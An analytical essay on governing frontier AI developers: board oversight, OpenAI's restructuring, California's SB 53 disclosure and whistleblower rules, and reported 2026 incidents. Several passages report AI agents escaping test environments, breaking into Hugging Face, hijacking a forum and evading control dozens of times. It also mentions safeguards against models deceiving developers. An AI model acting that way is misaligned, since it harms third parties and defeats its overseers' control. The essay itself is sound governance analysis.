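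Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the removal. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Five days after the removal, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to remove him and kept a seat.

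The old board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors were formally protected from removal, but that did not help them when their decision could have left the company with almost no staff. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left, argued in The Economist in 2024 that a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

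WilmerHale found that the directors removed the chief executive because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode should not be read as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous release. The directors also gave employees very little explanation, and staff might have reacted differently to a finding about a specific model. The episode still suggests an advantage of a defined veto, since employees seem less likely to threaten to resign over a two-month delay to one model than over the sudden loss of their chief executive.

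### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In a restructuring completed on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation controls the Group through a right to appoint and remove its directors, which does not depend on the size of the foundation's stake.

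The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, investigated OpenAI's plan and obtained commitments before allowing it to proceed. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board. He is not a member of the Group's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

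OpenAI's arrangement provides a clearly stronger defined veto than anything Anthropic has published about its trust. The committee does not have to prove that managers broke a rule, so it could have acted on a concern for which OpenAI had no threshold, such as the testers' unease about GPT-4o. Enforcement is also better, because an attorney general owns no OpenAI shares and can go to court. But attorneys general have many other duties, answer to voters or governors whose priorities change, and are unlikely to learn of a private override unless someone inside the company tells them.

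Appointment is OpenAI's weaker point. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, including Altman. Directors who have just approved a launch as members of the Group's board are not very likely to use the foundation's power to remove themselves for approving it. Kolter's position makes the committee somewhat more independent than the foundation as a whole, but its other members sat on both boards. The same directors could presumably also change the committee's membership, within limits the attorneys general would accept.

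### Boards that rely on management's reports

None of these powers helps a board that receives a biased finding. Suppose a company's rule is to withhold any model with more than a 5% chance of enabling a serious attack. An unbiased assessment would put the chance at 8%, but the team used a weak test and management reports 4%. Directors who follow the rule will approve the release. Even if they read the report closely and question the managers at length, the answers will come from people who believe, or want the board to believe, that the figure is 4%.

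As in the earlier numerical example, suspicion has a drawback. A board that doubled every risk estimate would stop this model, but it would also stop one whose risk an honest team had correctly put at 3%.

Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes worked. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to WilmerHale's review.

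Directors can learn from documents what a briefing leaves out. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the board in 2022 that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked to see the records and found that the panel had approved only one. The board already had the formal right to see such records, but it gained some real authority only when a director knew which ones to request.

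Anthropic's trustees have a similar right. Morley and colleagues describe a broad power to request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This power is useful to trustees who already suspect something, but less useful when nobody ran a test or recorded its result. The trustees can also comment publicly, as they do at the end of Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report, but only on what they know.

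OpenAI said in September 2024 that its leaders would brief the Safety and Security Committee on the evaluations of major models. Even with a veto over every release, a committee that depended only on these briefings could leave most of the real authority with management. The Transluce pilot is small, but it will give the committee at least one account that managers did not write. Anthropic could give its trustees a similarly independent account by having METR send them its unredacted findings.

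### No documented case of a stopped release

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stopping or delaying a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Management ordered the known delays. In July 2025, for instance, Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests.

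This public record is hard to interpret because a powerful committee and an ignored one could have the same record. The committee may never have objected to anything, or it may have objected privately. A credible veto can also work without anyone using it, because managers who expect a refusal will fix the model first or not propose the release.

A company could show whether its committee ever challenges management without revealing secrets. It could publish how many releases the committee reviewed each year, how often the committee asked for more tests or safeguards, and how often it delayed a launch. If the committee reviewed 40 releases and imposed conditions on six, outsiders would know that it sometimes disagreed with management. They would have reason to ask how it got its information if it had changed nothing. Trivial conditions could easily inflate these figures, so an outside evaluator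 should confirm them against the committee's records.

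## Duties to disclose safety plans, risks and incidents

A law can force a company to publish some of what its directors see in private. The main American example is SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

### How a published rule exposes an override

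Suppose a company has a private 5% limit on a model's chance of enabling a serious attack. Its tests put a new model at 8%, and the managers release it anyway. Outsiders can't object because they don't know either number. If the company had to publish the limit in advance, the managers couldn't claim afterwards that it had always been 10%. Outsiders would still need the test result to notice the override, and an explanation of the decision to judge it.

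| What the company discloses | Fault it mainly addresses | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan: what it tests for and which results stop a release | Decision capture | A public framework |
| Test results | Findings capture | Public summaries at each release |
| Decisions, with reasons | Decision capture | No separate duty |
| Incidents | Both, after the fact | Confidential reports to the state |

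Incidents are a check on earlier findings. If a company rates the chance of an AI agent escaping its test environment as very low, and agents then escape ten times in a year, the assessment was probably wrong. An incident can also prompt people to ask whether anyone had warned the managers.

The gap in the third row matters most for overrides. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it will review its risk assessments when deciding on a release, but not to explain why it released a particular model. A useful explanation might read, for example, "we measured 8%, our limit is 5%, and we released the model for these reasons". A duty to explain might work in large part because companies would be very reluctant to write that.

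### The duties in SB 53

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

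The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The main disclosure duties are:

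- A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to cover the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally.
- When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a report. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
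- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
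- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. A large one may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework either.

The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This is sensible, since a company that risked a fine for every honest mistake would publish as little as it could. But it also limits what the ban can do about findings capture, which can happen without anyone lying. The state would have to show that a sincere but overoptimistic statement was unreasonable, which is difficult in a field without settled methods.

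Companies can change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law doesn't clearly forbid a company from loosening a rule, releasing a model under the new rule the next day and explaining the change four weeks later. The company would still have to explain the change, and outsiders could compare the dates.

Much of the information never becomes public. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must generally describe what they removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send legislators and the governor a yearly report containing only anonymized and aggregated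 information about incidents. The state may therefore learn a good deal from the incident reports without customers or journalists getting anything they could use as evidence against a particular company.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest company that counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty equals about 18 hours of its revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, or about a week of that company's revenue. The fine will rarely outweigh the gain from releasing a major model on time. If the law deters overrides, it probably does so because a proven violation would embarrass the company and help other people sue it.

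### Models below the compute threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts later training, so these models do not fall under the law.

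Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and a commenter on that post thinks its largest models probably are above it. But most of the duties apply only to the individual models above the threshold. For a model below it, SB 53 doesn't require a release report or a summary of internal-use risks, and only encourages the company to report incidents. The ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk doesn't cover such a model either. Anthropic publishes test reports on its models anyway, but apparently did so voluntarily for most of its 2026 releases.

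The threshold can also treat similar models inconsistently. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the law doesn't cover the model. An upgrade that uses another 2 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the upgraded model. If the company then builds a better model from scratch by a more efficient method, using 5 × 10^25, the duties don't apply to it, even though it is now the company's most capable and perhaps most dangerous model.

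Outsiders usually can't tell which models the disclosure duties cover, because companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that people had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, but since June it has proposed a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate other companies.

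Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would delay the problem by about two years. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. That would track the danger better, but a capability threshold relies on test results, and the company usually runs the tests. A company that underestimated its model would escape the duty to report on it. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company's optimism is less likely to distort it.

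SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models are covered, which is hard when coverage depends on a secret compute figure. The department can only recommend changes, so legislators would have to make them.

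### Alleged breaches in the first year

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first prominent allegation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the report it had published with the model.

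OpenAI published its reading of the rule at the same time as the decision that depended on it, which defeats much of the purpose of writing a rule in advance, even if OpenAI had meant the rule that way all along. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and expert judgement. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had the same kind of safeguards in place, this time for its internal use of models.

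The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports on the three major releases that followed (GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control.

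If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which by law includes the risk of a model evading control. OpenAI might argue that its other published tests were a sufficient summary, or that the models used too little compute for the law to apply. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

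The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

### Incidents that came to light late

In the year's most prominent incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. The event triggered no duty under SB 53, so OpenAI announced it voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

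McCandlish blames the compute threshold for the gap. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. But the definition of an incident seems to be at least as big an obstacle. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposed data but hurt nobody could easily meet none of these conditions, whatever the compute threshold.

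OpenAI's proposed definition would cover conduct that could breach another party's security and expose its confidential information, which fits the Hugging Face case. The definition would apparently exclude an attack by agents on the developer's own systems, even though such an attack could be the more serious warning about loss of control.

Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed in early September that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a new reporting process, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It disclosed four more in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them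 until months after they occurred.

Late discovery is a problem for any reporting law. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that takes 90 days to notice one can report it 105 days after it happened and still be on time. A company with good monitoring has to report sooner and will probably have more to report, so it may look worse than a careless rival. A duty to monitor would help, and OpenAI's proposal includes one.

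California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The September and October disclosures covered ten incidents. Some of the 80 may have been trivial, and the two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

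No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint seeks an injunction, and its caption cites California's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's disclosure rules provide only for fines. Published safety promises can apparently matter in court even where the law that required them is weak, because a plaintiff can compare them with what the company did.

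### The duty to report clinical trials

Medicine has a disclosure duty that the state rarely enforces, and trial sponsors often fail to meet it. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public registry, generally within a year of completing the main measurements. For *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total, leaving about 1,500 trials with no posted results.

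The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government, so commercial interest can't be the main reason for the missing results. Sponsors with many trials also complied much more often than those with few, perhaps because they had staff for the paperwork. Frontier developers are large companies with few reports to file, so they will probably meet deadlines more often than the average trial sponsor, but meeting deadlines is little evidence that their reports will be frank.

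The Food and Drug Administration can fine a sponsor up to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation, for each day that a violation continues beyond 30 days after a formal notice. After 100 such days, the fines could reach $1 million, the same as SB 53's cap. But the agency didn't send its first formal notice until April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron. By the end of 2024 it had announced only a handful of notices and no fines.

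The trial system has one great advantage over SB 53, which is that sponsors have to register a trial near its start. This makes missing results visible, and DeVito and colleagues could measure compliance from public data without anyone's permission. California has no register of safety tests, so an omitted result can't be detected this way. A confidential register of planned tests, filed with the state before the company runs them, would make it harder to suppress results. It wouldn't stop a company from trying out a test informally before registering it, and it would be a nuisance for researchers who change their tests every week.

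### Vague plans and unchecked claims

Critics can object that a duty to publish and follow a plan rewards companies for promising little. SB 53 gives this objection some support. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them", meaning the companies, "to choose what the rules are". OpenAI is open to the September allegation because it promised specific tiers. A company that had promised only to "assess risks appropriately" would have been almost impossible to catch breaking its promise. If the state punishes broken promises and ignores vague ones, companies' lawyers will presumably remove the numbers from the next version of the plan.

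The law limits vagueness a little by requiring every framework to address how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. Vagueness can also hurt a company when customers and reporters can compare its framework with others. But it would be better for the state to set a minimum level of detail, for example by requiring each threshold to specify a test, a result and the action that follows. The company would still write its own rules, but they would have to be specific enough for someone to tell when it had broken them.

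Unchecked claims are a harder problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. According to the report, this evidence should help policymakers who must otherwise choose between acting too early and acting too late. The report also concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

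The report is probably right about the value of gathering evidence, but its description of the law seems generous. SB 53 relies heavily on trusting companies and provides little verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, and the attorney general can sue. No provision requires an outside audit or gives a state agency the right to test a model or inspect a company's records. A company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it may lawfully use none. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but his complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

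Some of the report's contributors have since joined companies regulated by the law it examines, and one has joined the government. Cuéllar, the former trustee, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which badly needs people who know the subject. But even an expert official who receives a summary of a company's internal risks cannot tell whether something was left out, unless somebody who saw the original is willing to say so.

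## Legal protection for AI company whistleblowers

An employee who reveals that a company suppressed or overrode a safety finding may lose their job and sometimes a great deal of company stock. SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers since January 2026. Before then, the law mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous AI model was usually legal.

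### The gap in ordinary law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead protected workers one industry at a time, starting with fields such as nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws generally don't cover warnings about AI safety. They add that most states protect only reports of a legal violation, though New York is an exception.

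California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report a problem to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or fix it. But they need reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation (Seyfarth Shaw, *Cal-Peculiarities*, 2024). An employee who thought in 2024 that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon would have struggled to meet that condition, because no law clearly prohibited the company from releasing the model.

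Contracts made the problem worse. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused in 2024 and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reports that he also wrote to Sam Altman that year about the company's non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements.

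In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that no law yet prohibited. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. SB 53 later adopted part of the request for an anonymous channel, but not the protection for going public.

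### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. Their strongest protections apply to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people this includes, and a court may have to decide. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, so anyone working on information security might count. A narrower reading would include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

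In the text that AGORA reproduces, a covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's disclosure rules, including a company's failure to follow its own safety framework. The employee can also report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Catastrophic risk means nearly the same here as in the disclosure rules, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

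Unlike the disclosure rules, the whistleblower sections cover danger from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, not just those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above that threshold, its covered employees can also report a catastrophic danger from the many Claude models below it, for which the company doesn't have to produce a release report.

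The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation, but does not have to be right. Suppose a careful test puts a model's chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack at 8%, and a better test later puts it at 1%. An employee who reported the first result would still be protected if the belief was reasonable at the time.

The permitted recipients are:

- the Attorney General, including through an existing state hotline
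- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting notices at work and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it.

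Large frontier developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The quarterly sharing gives the board some information that managers might otherwise have kept from it. But a report filed just after one quarterly update could take three months to reach the board, and by then the company may have released the model the report was about.

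Anonymity may also offer little protection in practice. If only six people saw a test result, managers can probably guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly bar them from trying to find out. An employee can use the internal channel in good faith, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who was sincere but careless could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

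### Proving retaliation

Companies can usually give another reason for firing an employee who raises concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

SB 53 makes such disputes easier for employees to win. Under section 1107.1, as FindLaw publishes it, the employee must first show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

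Suppose a court finds a 60% chance that an employee's report contributed to their firing, and a 65% chance that the company would have fired them anyway for poor work. The employee wins, because 60% is enough to show that the report contributed, but 65% is not enough to prove the company's defense. The company needs clear and convincing evidence, a standard that has no official number but is well above 50%. If it had needed only to show that its explanation was more likely than not, it would have won.

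The court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It can also order temporary relief during the case, such as telling the company to stop the retaliation. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order.

These protections apply only if the law covers the concern being reported. The executive's reported concerns don't seem to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably need to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

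### Three employees

Suppose a large frontier developer states in its published framework that it will withhold any model with more than a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills hundreds of people. A test puts a new model at 8%, and managers release it anyway. Maya, an employee on the safety team, ran the test. Tom, an independent contractor whom the company hired to help, saw the same result. Lena, a researcher who works on making models faster, read about it in an internal document.

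| Disclosure | Maya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells California's attorney general that the company broke its framework | Protected | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Tells a journalist or an outside nonprofit | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

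Maya is in the strongest position. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and she can report both the violation of the framework and the danger itself to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or the internal channel. California's general whistleblower law also lets her report the violation to other government agencies, such as the Office of Emergency Services.

But protecting Maya's job doesn't stop the release. The attorney general could sue the company for breaking its framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The state may pass her report to legislators, the governor or federal authorities, but California's public records law does not apply to it, so the public might never hear of it.

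Maya's protection would also be weaker if the company had written no rule. Suppose she had warned instead about a model as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and believed it would seriously harm several hundred users. This would not qualify as a catastrophic risk, which has to involve a single incident, because the users would be harmed separately, on different days. With neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation of the company's framework to report, she would have to find another law that the company had violated, perhaps one against misleading consumers.

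Tom saw what Maya saw, but SB 53 and the general law protect employees, and Tom is a contractor. The company could end his contract if he reported the result, and if he had signed a confidentiality agreement, SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts would not help him. Earlier drafts of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them late in the process. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A California Legislature analysis dates the Assembly's amendments to September 5, 2025, 24 days before the bill became law.

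Tom might argue that he is really an employee. LawAI thinks this could work for contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* likewise advises developers to check their contractors' agreements, because California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers. But no court has tested this argument under SB 53, so relying on it would be a considerable risk. As a member of the public, he can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law does not protect him for doing so, and an alarming test score does not normally count as an incident.

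Tom's position resembles that of evaluators from METR or Transluce who work inside a developer but are employed by their own organization. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organizations at the last minute. The general law would probably stop such an organization from firing an employee for reporting a developer's violation to the state. It wouldn't stop the developer from ending the organization's access, which could hurt the evaluator just as much.

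Lena could safely have told the attorney general that the company broke its framework. The general law protects any employee who reports a violation, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. Because she told a reporter instead, the company can fire her for breaching confidentiality. Telling a nonprofit that studies AI risk would have been no safer. Asking a lawyer for confidential advice would have been safer, and Ganz and Koch mention charities that help employees find free legal and technical advice.

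If Lena had gone to the attorney general before going to the reporter, the law would still protect her disclosure to the attorney general. The company would say it fired her for going to the reporter. The dispute would then be about which disclosure was the real reason, and an admitted leak would give the company a strong defence.

### Critics and defenders

Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that these limits make the law "all but unusable" for whistleblowers. The law leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees in other roles, any of whom might notice a danger. It also sets a far higher threshold for harm than other whistleblower laws do. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to be serious enough under the law's wording, while New York protects reports of significant danger to even one person.

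The threshold is especially awkward for AI because the risks are so uncertain. An employee may have good evidence that a model can help with a weapon but little idea whether an attack would kill 20 people or 2,000. "Reasonable cause" should protect an honest estimate, but employees deciding whether to risk their careers will worry about how a court might later judge that estimate.

Covered employees can report a danger before any incident occurs, so Luskin's objection that they should not need to wait for dramatic harm does not apply to this law. The law uses critical safety incidents to define which jobs make an employee covered. Luskin also considers the required level of belief unusually strict, but LawAI's description of "reasonable cause" as friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law seems closer to the text.

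Lawyers disagree about what remedies an employee who wins can get. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, while Greenberg Traurig says employees can also seek damages. The new sections do not mention damages, but they preserve remedies under other laws, so an employee who reported a violation can probably claim damages under the general law. The disagreement matters most when someone like Maya reports a danger that breaks no law.

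The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in that much in about ten minutes. The cost of a lawsuit and the bad publicity probably deter companies much more.

Defenders can reply that the law still protects much that California law previously did not. LawAI, which shares many of the critics' concerns, thinks the main success is that employees can report many more safety problems. Any employee can now tell the state that a company misrepresented its safety practices or ignored its framework, because SB 53 made both illegal. These reports matter because the state has no routine way to verify what companies disclose. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower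 tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Ganz and Koch accept that the new rights are unprecedented but think the law puts too much responsibility on employees. If staff discover a new danger after a model's release, the company has no clear duty to report it until something goes wrong. Until then, an employee has to decide whether to report it and risk losing their job.

The state also has to understand what whistleblowers report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by Koch's organization, the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. People who answer such a survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, but a unanimous result is still discouraging. The attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, which may help potential whistleblowers more than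 some changes to the statute would.

### Evidence from other industries

Research on corporate fraud provides some evidence on whether employees expose wrongdoing that official monitors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that could be attributed, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

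Financial rewards seemed to make a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health care companies often bill the government, and a federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. The comparison isn't an experiment, and health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

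SB 53 doesn't provide rewards for whistleblowers, and its fines are too small to fund attractive ones. A reward of 30 percent of the maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, well below the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked. A damaging report may also reduce the value of an employee's stock, even if the company never retaliates.

Legal protection has often disappointed the people who relied on it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly analysed more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to administrative judges. These rates understate the share of deserving employees who obtained some remedy, because they exclude settlements and some of the complaints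 were presumably weak.

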